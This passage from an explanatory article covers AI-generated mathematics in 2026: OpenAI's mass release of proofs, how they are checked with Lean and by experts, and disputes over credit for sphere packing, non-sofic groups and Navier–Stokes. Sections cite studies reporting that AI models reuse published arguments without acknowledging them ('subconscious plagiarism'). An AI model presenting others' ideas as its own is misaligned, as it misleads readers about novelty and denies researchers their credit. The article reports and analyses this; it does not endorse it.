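   Manuscript A  (contains the sign error)
      |
      +----> Manuscript B  (uses the faulty construction)
      |
      +----> Manuscript C  (uses the faulty construction)

Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers

   Paper on elliptic curves -----+
                                 +----> Hilbert's tenth problem
   Paper on modularity ----------+
```

A wrong sign in one manuscript can invalidate proofs in others that rely on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose manuscript A uses a real number *x* with *x*² = 5 − 3, such as the square root of 2. If the author copied a sign wrongly and the equation should be *x*² = 3 − 5, then *x*² would be −2, and no such real number exists. Manuscripts B and C both start with the *x* from A. Every later step may be valid, and a referee who read only B would find nothing wrong, but neither paper has proved its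 theorem.

The theorems in B and C could still be true, and their author can still prove them by repairing A, finding another *x*, or using an argument that doesn't need *x*. OpenAI's decision to clarify dependencies matters because readers who find a mistake in one paper need to know which others to doubt.

The 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, which exposes it to the same risk. Leech and colleagues described both results as unconfirmed on 10 October.

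If each paper in such a group has probability *p* of being sound on its own, and the errors are independent, then the probability that a paper relying on *k* others has a complete proof is

$$p^{k+1}$$

With *p* = 0.95 and *k* = 2, this is about 86%. If Lean had checked the two supporting papers, it would be close to 95%. The 0.95 is only illustrative. One model also wrote all three papers, so their errors may well be related. Still, it makes sense to start by formalising the papers that others rely on.

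The paper on the zeta function, for example, is safer to build on. Four other manuscripts in the release cite it, though their proofs may not all depend on it. The paper came with Lean code, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis also implies its main theorem, so a paper that uses only that theorem would hold even if the zeta paper's October proof had failed.

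### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

The three withdrawn papers, 0.4% of the 722, are the ones OpenAI has admitted it could not repair. That would be an extraordinarily low error rate for mathematics, but estimating the error rate would also require knowing how many of the papers somebody had read carefully enough to find a fatal mistake.

Few people seem to have done so. In mid-November the committee behind a new discussion forum, MathHelm (2026), wrote that people had not verified most of the manuscripts. Each of the committee's seven mathematicians and computer scientists could assess only a small part of the collection. A long proof can take weeks to read, as Granville found, so even a keen specialist might have had little to report by then.

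Machine checking covers some of the work that people have not read. Leech and colleagues put the share of manuscripts with complete Lean proofs at 42%, and Kevin Buzzard's blog gave a figure of about 45% in November. That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code. The 45% is a generous estimate of how much Lean has verified, because some of the code does not cover a paper's main theorem and, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

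Suppose, for simplicity, that every fatal error is in one of the 400 manuscripts without code. The estimated number of faulty manuscripts then depends on what share of them OpenAI and its readers have already found.

| Share of faulty papers found so far | Faulty papers in total | Share of the 400 without code |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 12 | 3% |
| 10% | 30 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 60 | 15% |

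Nobody knows which row is closest. The three failures came from a single mistake, so they provide less evidence than three separate mistakes would. The count also depends on what qualifies as an error. Adding all 14 revised manuscripts raises the share to 2.4%, but some of those revisions only made a correct paper clearer.

A random sample would give a much better estimate of the error rate than the number of withdrawals does, because it would not depend on which papers happened to attract readers. If experts read 40 randomly chosen papers without code and found two false proofs, the estimated error rate would be 5%. The estimate would still be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 17%.

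### Batches that experts graded

Earlier in 2026, experts did grade two smaller batches of AI-written proofs. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its AI system for mathematical research, on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's questions. An automatic check reduced the output to 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians gave clear grades to 200 of them.

In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from specialists who had already found the answers. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts believed at least five of the ten attempts were likely to be correct. They at first thought one attempt was right but later changed their minds.

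| Batch | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on Erdős problems, early 2026 | 200 candidate solutions | 137 fundamentally flawed, 50 correct only for an unintended reading of the problem, 13 correct as intended |
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 attempts by OpenAI's model | At least 5 likely correct |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | No systematic grading | 3 withdrawn and 14 revised within a day |

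The error rates in the first two rows are from earlier systems. Two thirds of Aletheia's candidates failed, but the October model was far stronger and Lean has checked hundreds of its proofs, so that failure rate should not be applied to the remaining manuscripts.

The grading methods are still useful. Google DeepMind's mathematicians judged every candidate they could, including bad ones, so they could report a meaningful percentage. They also separated proofs with false steps from proofs that answer an unintended version of the question. A withdrawal count would combine the two kinds or miss the second, since a proof of the wrong version contains no false step and its author may see no reason to withdraw it. Expert grades are provisional too, as the reversed verdict in First Proof shows. If reviewers can misjudge one of ten proofs they were asked to examine, casual readers of a much larger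 collection will miss more errors.

### What AGMAI had asked for

A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI, 2026) set out how an AI lab should publish results that none of its staff understand. The group had announced its formation on 21 September. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it, and its members include the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

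After OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details, the group had asked mathematicians how to release such results responsibly. It says that a "clear plurality" of the more than 600 people who replied supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a survey, so the recommendations may not represent the whole profession.

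AGMAI begins by asking labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The rest of the document is for labs that continue anyway. It says they should release significant results as soon as possible and pay for the work of understanding them, but let mathematicians direct that work.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's October release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
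| Search the literature and cite the source of each idea, even if the model found it independently | Readers found missing citations and attribution | Mostly unmet |
| Write each proof like a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements | Readers found many papers very hard to follow | Mostly unmet |
| Use an independent repository that gives each paper a permanent identifier and records changes | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, with a public change log | Unmet, apart from recording changes |
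| Publish the model's name, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost | Prompts and summaries for ten proofs; an average computing time | Partly met |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what remains | Lean code for about 45% of papers | Partly met |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems | Partly met |
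| Fund human understanding through an existing nonprofit | $5 million pledged nine days later | Partly met |

The poor write-ups are the hardest to excuse. AGMAI notes that language models can easily improve a first draft substantially, and says labs should do this themselves instead of leaving it to mathematicians. A lab that cannot reach a human standard should still do the best its models allow. OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release, but a model that can settle an open problem in a few hours could presumably have spent another hour rewriting the proof.

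Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* had already reported complaints in August about the citations in OpenAI's ten results.

OpenAI was more open about its failures in October than it had been in August. In August it said that each of those ten results had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The October total gives a success rate of 9%, since the model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier announcement had suggested a rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, which is why AGMAI wants labs to explain how they choose problems.

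OpenAI gave much less information about cost. It reported an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computing. Because prompts are available for only ten proofs, outsiders cannot tell how much human guidance the other results needed.

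OpenAI came closer to what the group wanted on formalisation, because its general warning and list of Lean files gave readers some idea of what remained unchecked. Readers would still benefit if each paper stated whether Lean had checked the main theorem, a single lemma or nothing.

The Association for Human Mathematics, an independent group of mathematicians, judged the release more severely in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). It complained that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its first request. It wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and urged them to stop working with the company.

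That complaint is fair under AGMAI's opening request. But in the same document, AGMAI also asks labs to release significant results quickly. OpenAI already had the results by October, and keeping them secret would have left mathematicians working on problems the model had solved. The better objection is to the state of the manuscripts when OpenAI released them.

### Who has done the repair

Two and a half weeks after the release, four mathematicians started a public project to rewrite the manuscripts. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's write-ups "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". They invited anyone from students to professors to improve the write-ups in a shared GitHub repository, and asked for volunteers to review changes in each branch of mathematics.

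The project takes on the first two jobs on AGMAI's list, which the group had assigned to the labs. Its reviewers also have a difficult task, because someone who rewrites a proof more clearly may hide a gap that was visible in the awkward original, or may credit the wrong paper. A revised version is useful only if someone who knows the field compares it with the original.

MathHelm, a forum that opened in November, collects comments on the manuscripts rather than new versions of them. Its founders had found that useful remarks were scattered across the internet and easy to miss. Researchers register under their real names and can discuss a whole paper, question one step or upload notes. The forum bars organisations from training AI models on what they write.

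Such partial comments suit this collection. A mathematician who checks only Lemma 4 would not submit that as a referee's report, but if five people check different lemmas, a sixth reader can start from their work. However, a page of friendly remarks can look like approval even when nobody has examined the hardest step. A forum could reduce this risk by showing which parts of a proof nobody has checked.

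ProofForum, the site Trombetti presented two weeks before OpenAI's release, would record when mathematicians consider a proof correct. Trombetti wants verification to count as a visible contribution in its own right. If a model writes 50 pages and a mathematician turns them into a clear five-page argument, he thinks the mathematician has made a real intellectual contribution. The site would also save effort by recording what models have already tried, including failures.

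Trombetti has posted AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known collection of group theory questions, without checking every detail, which he says is partly the point of the experiment. As with OpenAI's manuscripts, other people have to find the mistakes, but Trombetti has only a few papers, labels them as unchecked and posts them on ProofForum, a site built for the purpose. If hundreds of people did the same, ProofForum would also need a queue.

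Volunteers can find errors and publish repairs, but none of the three projects can correct OpenAI's official version. Readers may find different versions of the same theorem in different places unless OpenAI links to the repairs or adopts them.

### Who should pay for checking

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. The total combines money with other resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million and that the announcements gave no separate figures for Anthropic or the foundation. The two companies will also give supported researchers access to AI tools and computing.

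The foundation will choose what to fund from researchers' proposals, which matches AGMAI's advice that neither the labs nor AGMAI itself should decide. This also reduces a conflict of interest, because a mathematician who finds a fatal error in an OpenAI manuscript does not depend on OpenAI for the next grant. Some conflict remains, since the foundation may want OpenAI to contribute again.

The programme supports workshops, conferences and other activities, which may not include paying someone to read a proof line by line. It also started after volunteers had begun work. Another call, Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), has a 1 December deadline for grants in 2027.

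A rough calculation suggests that money for reading is not the main obstacle. At ten hours each, reading all 719 manuscripts once would take 7,190 hours, or about four years of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost about $720,000. By Leech and colleagues' rough estimate, the computing for the 372 successful results cost between $37,000 and $372,000. One careful reading would cost more than producing the results, but much less than the $5 million OpenAI has pledged. If the whole pledge went to reading these manuscripts at the same rate, it would pay for about 70 hours of reading per manuscript.

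Ten hours is too little time to check a 199-page proof, and a single reader may miss an error. The larger difficulty is finding qualified readers. Only a handful of specialists may be able to judge a paper on modularity, and most are already busy with students, teaching and refereeing. A grant can free them from teaching for a term, but it cannot quickly train more specialists. The cheapest way to help may be for labs to write up their proofs better, because every hour this saves a specialist can go to the next paper.

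Mathematicians disagree about their responsibilities toward AI-generated papers. MathHelm's founders say that nobody is obliged to check them, but that anyone who reads one should share what they find. Huiberts, who calls the manuscripts "exhaust fumes" from OpenAI's internal testing, puts the responsibility on whoever publishes the result. She thinks an expert who obtains a proof by prompting a model takes on an author's usual duties, and that OpenAI refused those duties while preventing its customers from taking them on.

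OpenAI's comparison with ordinary research manuscripts is only partly convincing. Human authors also post preprints with mistakes, and colleagues correct them without payment. But those authors have usually spent months on the argument and can answer a question about it the same day. They also rarely publish enough to keep a whole department busy. OpenAI's staff had prepared each manuscript when the company took responsibility for its ten August results, and preparing 722 that way is much harder.

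The company took more care with one of its next major results. On 26 October, it published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, with a statement entitled *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It released the written proof and a Lean version together, eight days after its model found the argument. This spared mathematicians from having to check whether the theorem was true, but they still had to work out why. Cohn regards that work as the purpose of academic mathematics, and no lab has yet said how much of it it will fund.

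## Uncredited sources and disputes over priority

Readers of OpenAI's October manuscripts complained about missing citations as well as errors. Disputes over credit for AI-generated mathematics had begun a year earlier. People have used the word "plagiarism" for three different failures: a lab announces a result that someone has already proved, a lab reuses a published idea without crediting its source, or a researcher's unpublished work reaches a model through the researcher's own conversations with it.

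| Failure | Evidence that would establish it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A known result announced as new | An earlier paper that proves the same statement | Anyone who finds the paper |
| A published idea reused without credit | An earlier paper with the same argument, and no citation where the new paper uses it | Specialists who can read both papers |
| Unpublished work that reached a model through its users | Records of the model's training data and of what it could read while working | The company that runs the model |

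None of this evidence proves intent. Under US policy, plagiarism is misconduct only if it is intentional, knowing or reckless, so a misconduct charge also requires evidence of what the authors knew or ignored.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten of Paul Erdős's problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, went further, claiming that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers, unknown to Bloom, that already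 solved the problems.

Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, had made a similar announcement. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing", and Bubeck backtracked the next day, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus.

GPT-5's search was useful because finding an obscure paper that settles a problem saves other people from solving it again. Bloom's label "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. Sellke described the result accurately, but Weil did not, and his error was easy to prove because the papers GPT-5 had found contradicted him.

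### Sphere packing and an argument from 2016

The complaints about the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026 were harder to judge. They were about the ideas in two of the proofs, and nobody disputed that the theorems were new. The company had found the results with Astra, its next major model.

One result concerns how tightly equal balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. In three dimensions, they can fill at most about 74% of the volume. In most higher dimensions nobody knows the best arrangement, so mathematicians prove upper limits on how much of the space the balls can fill. OpenAI's paper lowers the best known limit. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented that argument as its own.

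Scientific American does not describe the argument, but the field's standard method, which Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003, shows how much can depend on a single idea. Suppose the balls' centres form a lattice, a regularly repeating grid, and are at least a distance *r* apart. Let *V* be the volume of space per ball. The method uses a function *f* that is zero or negative at every distance of *r* or more. Its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a combination of waves, must be positive at zero and never negative.

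A classical identity, Poisson summation, relates two totals. Adding up *f* over the whole grid gives the same number as adding up *f̂* over a related grid and dividing by *V*. In the first total, every centre except the one at zero contributes zero or less, so the total is at most *f*(0). The second total is at least *f̂*(0)/*V*. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{V} \le \frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)}.$$

The left side is the number of balls per unit of volume, so one well-chosen function limits how densely balls can be packed in any lattice. Cohn and Elkies proved the same limit for irregular arrangements. Given the function, the rest of the proof takes a few lines, so an author who took the function from another paper without credit would have taken most of the proof, even if every sentence was new.

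To test Miller's charge, a specialist would compare the steps of the two papers and check what OpenAI cited. The American Mathematical Society and AGMAI both expect a citation whether Astra learned the argument from the 2016 paper in training or found it independently.

### The first non-sofic group

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of points can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For example, the whole numbers under addition are sofic. With 1,000 points on a circle, each number *k* from −10 to 10 can be represented by moving every point *k* places. Applying 3 and then 4 moves every point 7 places, which matches 3 + 4 = 7.

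For about 27 years, nobody knew whether every group was sofic, until Astra constructed one that is not. Scientific American reported that the key step in the construction combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-authored the 2019 paper, called the step "creative and at the same time elementary".

Thom's work with Gábor Kun uses expanders, which are sparse networks where separating a large part requires cutting many links. For certain groups, any accurate imitation by rearranged points must consist mostly of expanders, which leaves it very little flexibility. If a group's rules require a property that such rigid networks cannot have, no accurate imitation exists and the group is not sofic.

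Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he blamed the publicity instead. OpenAI had said in its announcement that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", although the two earlier papers had made such progress. It later changed the wording.

### The charge of misconduct

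Miller went much further than Fournier-Facio. He accused OpenAI of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and said the pattern "points to research misconduct". A spokesperson replied that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". OpenAI promised small updates to the paper that week.

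Authors should correct a missing credit, but in a paper of nearly 250 pages it could easily be an oversight. Two missing credits in ten results are more worrying, though in the soficity case the announcement seems to have been worse than the paper. The public evidence supports carelessness much better than deliberate omission. OpenAI had less excuse when readers found missing citations again in October, because by then it knew that its models reused ideas without naming their sources.

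No university or funding agency appears to have jurisdiction over the charge, since OpenAI itself paid for the work. Miller's practical remedy is a corrected citation.

### How often AI-written research reuses ideas

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search 50 AI-generated research documents for copied ideas. The experts found that twelve of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the original papers' authors. The documents did not acknowledge their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch the copying, since a model can describe a borrowed method in entirely new words.

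With 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%. The documents came from older models and concerned AI research, so the rate may not hold for current models or for mathematics. The instruction to look for copying was important because a referee who assumes a paper is original has little reason to search for the same method under another name.

In mathematics, Google DeepMind reported that eight of the 13 Erdős problems its system Aletheia solved as intended already had solutions in the literature. The other five answers seemed new. Most of the problems were neglected ones, which are more likely than famous problems to have a forgotten solution. The researchers warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying it as someone else's.

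### The problem behind the Navier–Stokes dispute

In the largest dispute over credit so far, the missing evidence is inside a company. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force. The second equation keeps the fluid's density constant. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

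Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Any of four results would count as a solution under its official description. Two would prove that flows without an outside force always stay smooth. The other two, labelled C and D, would give an example of a smooth starting flow and a smooth force that together lead to a breakdown.

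The difficulty in showing blow-up with a force is finding a flow whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. Any flow that blows up can be made to satisfy the equation by inserting it and defining the force *f* as whatever is left over, but *f* would then normally blow up too.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years combining infinitely many well-behaved flows, or layers, into one flow that blows up, when most specialists were using computer simulations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces this approach to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces may not be smooth.

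A simpler sum, of waves cos(4ᵏ*x*) with heights 2⁻ᵏ for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, shows why. The heights shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite, but the slopes of the waves grow like 2ᵏ, and the sum has no slope at any point. If the heights shrank much faster, the sum would be smooth. Anyone who wanted to complete the programme had to make the forces smooth in a roughly similar way while keeping the blow-up.

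### Two efforts in the same weeks

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, took up this programme with several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They describe the project as a personal collaboration, independent of Alpöge's employer, Anthropic. They proved blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two related systems. They also believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but held it back because the Lean check was not finished.

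OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached the full problem by a different route. After hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. It gave the four versions of the Navier–Stokes question to separate groups of AI agents. About 100 agents first proved blow-up for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents over from other problems. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof of versions C and D.

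| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Lean accepts Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler proof | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the new model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears the rumour and starts its agents | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to an OpenAI mathematician to explain that the collaboration is personal | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
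| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster | Both |
| 7 September, before midnight | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof and Lean code | Public record |

The rumour was wrong. The two mathematicians had not solved any of the Clay Institute's problems. OpenAI credits them with priority for the result on the Euler equations with a force, claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself and does not intend to claim the prize. Its own Euler theorem is stronger because it proves blow-up with no force, and zero counts as a smooth force. But that theorem came later, so the two mathematicians keep priority for theirs.

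Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called the two Spanish mathematicians the heroes of the story. OpenAI named neither of them in the main text of its announcement, although Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted efforts relied heavily on their work. This omission resembles what people complained about in August, and anyone can check it without access to OpenAI's records.

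### The calls on 6 September

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers. He and Alpöge could publish their Euler result one day before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, or Buckmaster could write up that proof alone, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship".

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from the authorship of Alpöge's own work. He did say that things "would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. His first message to Alpöge had offered the two mathematicians "all the academic accolades for this historic result".

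These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. Both men describe a proposal for a paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that would include Buckmaster as an author but exclude Alpöge because of his employer. Bubeck had some reason to keep a rival's employee away from OpenAI's internal model. But authorship depends on contribution, and neither Buckmaster nor Alpöge had seen the proof. If their earlier work contributed enough to make Buckmaster an author, it is hard to see why it would not also qualify Alpöge.

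When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was asking why anyone would risk a career on unfounded accusations. He says he withdrew the remark immediately, and he apologises for an "extremely poor choice of words". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Bubeck and his colleagues had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

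### Private sessions and training data

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training.

OpenAI has responded publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that the model ran on secure computers without live web access. But OpenAI also wrote that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely.

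When a company de-identifies data, it removes names and other personal details. This protects a customer's privacy much better than it protects an idea, because a strategy for making the force smooth remains the same strategy without a name attached. An anonymous Belgian researcher makes this point in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) and distinguishes three possible explanations: OpenAI used confidential drafts, it learned indirectly that an approach was promising, or its agents found a similar approach independently.

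Thom had already asked a similar question about the non-sofic group. He and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to discuss extensions of his joint work with Kun. After the August announcement, he asked Sellke and Bubeck whether those conversations had been in the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes Sellke's one-sentence reply, "that did not happen".

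When OpenAI published its more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, Thom concluded that Sellke could have answered only the question about direct access, and called the reply "plainly dishonest". According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom had switched off the use of his chats for training on 29 June, but this did not settle what had happened to earlier ones. He does not claim to have proof that OpenAI used his conversations, but wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial. OpenAI had not publicly replied by 10 September.

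| Question | The mathematicians' account | OpenAI's account | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the Navier–Stokes effort? | News of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress had reached OpenAI | A rumour about two solved problems | Whether the rumour mentioned an outside force |
| Did people or agents read the private drafts? | Buckmaster accuses nobody | No | Outsiders have not seen the logs |
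| Did data from the Codex sessions help train the model? | Buckmaster does not know | Unlikely, but possible | Whether it happened, and whether it mattered |
| Did Thom's chats help with the non-sofic group? | Thom suspects it but has no proof | "That did not happen" | What OpenAI checked before replying |
| How much did staff guide the agents? | Much more than Bubeck first said | "Very little human input" at first, then a description of staff steering the agents | How much the guidance contributed |

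The Next Web wrote in September that no independent process had tested the competing accounts of the calls. No inquiry or settlement appears to have become public since.

### How suspicious is a similar method?

Buckmaster considered it a warning sign that OpenAI's proof used a force, because few people were working on that approach. Thom was surprised that Astra had chosen his and Kun's approach when most specialists favoured another. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely the model was to choose the same approach without the private data.

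Let *q* be the probability, before anyone sees the proof, that private sessions gave the model useful help. Let *a* be the chance that it would use the same approach with that help, and *b* the chance that it would do so without it. After seeing the same approach, the probability of help is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}.$$

Suppose *q* is 5% and *a* is 90%. If the model would have chosen the approach half the time anyway, the probability rises only to 9%. If it would have done so just 5% of the time, the probability rises to 49%. These numbers are illustrative, but the two sides disagree about how likely the model was to choose the approach anyway.

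For Navier–Stokes, *b* was probably quite high. Statements C and D are in the official problem description, OpenAI assigned agents to both, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Thom has somewhat more reason to be surprised, although his 2019 paper was also public. In both disputes, the model's use of an unpublished step from the private drafts would be far stronger evidence than a shared general approach, but nobody has publicly identified such a step.

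The rumour may have mattered more than the drafts. OpenAI and Altman both acknowledge that the rumour started the effort. A lab that believes a rival has solved a problem has a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it, the sum reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Mathematicians have always reacted to gossip about each other's progress, but a lab can now assign 10,000 agents to a problem the same afternoon.

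### What Lean dates, logs and audits could show

Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, summarises Fortnow's observation that Lean proofs now serve as timestamps in disputes over priority. A checked proof with a reliable date shows that somebody had a complete argument by then, whereas a dated announcement might describe a proof that later fails. The date has to come from outside the author's computer, since anyone can change the date on a file. Unless someone independent recorded the date of 22 August, outsiders have to rely on Buckmaster's statement of that date.

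Researchers can obtain such a record without revealing their work. They run the file through a hash function, a program that turns it into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing one character of the file would produce a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the proof from the string. When the researchers later release the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they had it when they published the string. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have secured their claim this way in August and taken more time over the write-up.

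A Lean file cannot show where its ideas came from. If one mathematician tells another to combine layers and control the force, the resulting code looks the same as it would if the second had thought of this alone. Torres quotes Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, as saying that Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the discovery was fair.

Only OpenAI has most of the records that could answer the remaining questions.

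| Record | What it could show | What it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and agents' messages | When the idea of a smooth force first appeared, and whether a person suggested it | Influence from training |
| Logs of files and pages opened | Whether agents read the private drafts or the published papers | Influence from training |
| Account settings and data selection records | Whether OpenAI could use the sessions for training, and whether it did | That the sessions made no difference |
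| A search of the training data for distinctive passages | Whether text from the drafts survived | Summaries or other data derived from them |
| The same task given to a version trained without the sessions | Whether the model needed them | Chance, unless OpenAI repeats the test |

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. One person would need 7,500 hours to read them all at ten seconds each, but a program could quickly find the first mention of a particular construction. OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts and, later, the proof. These would have shown them what OpenAI's staff asked for, but not what the model had learned from its users.

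The data records are more sensitive because they contain other customers' work, but an independent auditor could examine them in confidence. The mathematicians would give the auditor passages from their drafts that had not appeared anywhere else, and the auditor would search for those passages and for close paraphrases. A match would prove that private work had entered the training data. Finding nothing would weaken the suspicion, but the search might still have missed data derived from the sessions.

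The last test in the table comes closest to measuring whether the sessions mattered. It would also be the most expensive, since one run cost millions of dollars. OpenAI could start with the Euler problem, which took about 100 agents 50 hours.

### The declaration by 25 Fields medallists

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) that the medalists discussed the text for only about a week because they considered the matter urgent. The signatories included Peter Scholze and Terence Tao. Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (2026).

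The medallists accept that language models can now solve important open problems, but they object to AI companies using those problems as benchmarks. They argue that mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also say that rushed announcements leave too little time to write a proper paper, identify what is new and cite related work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

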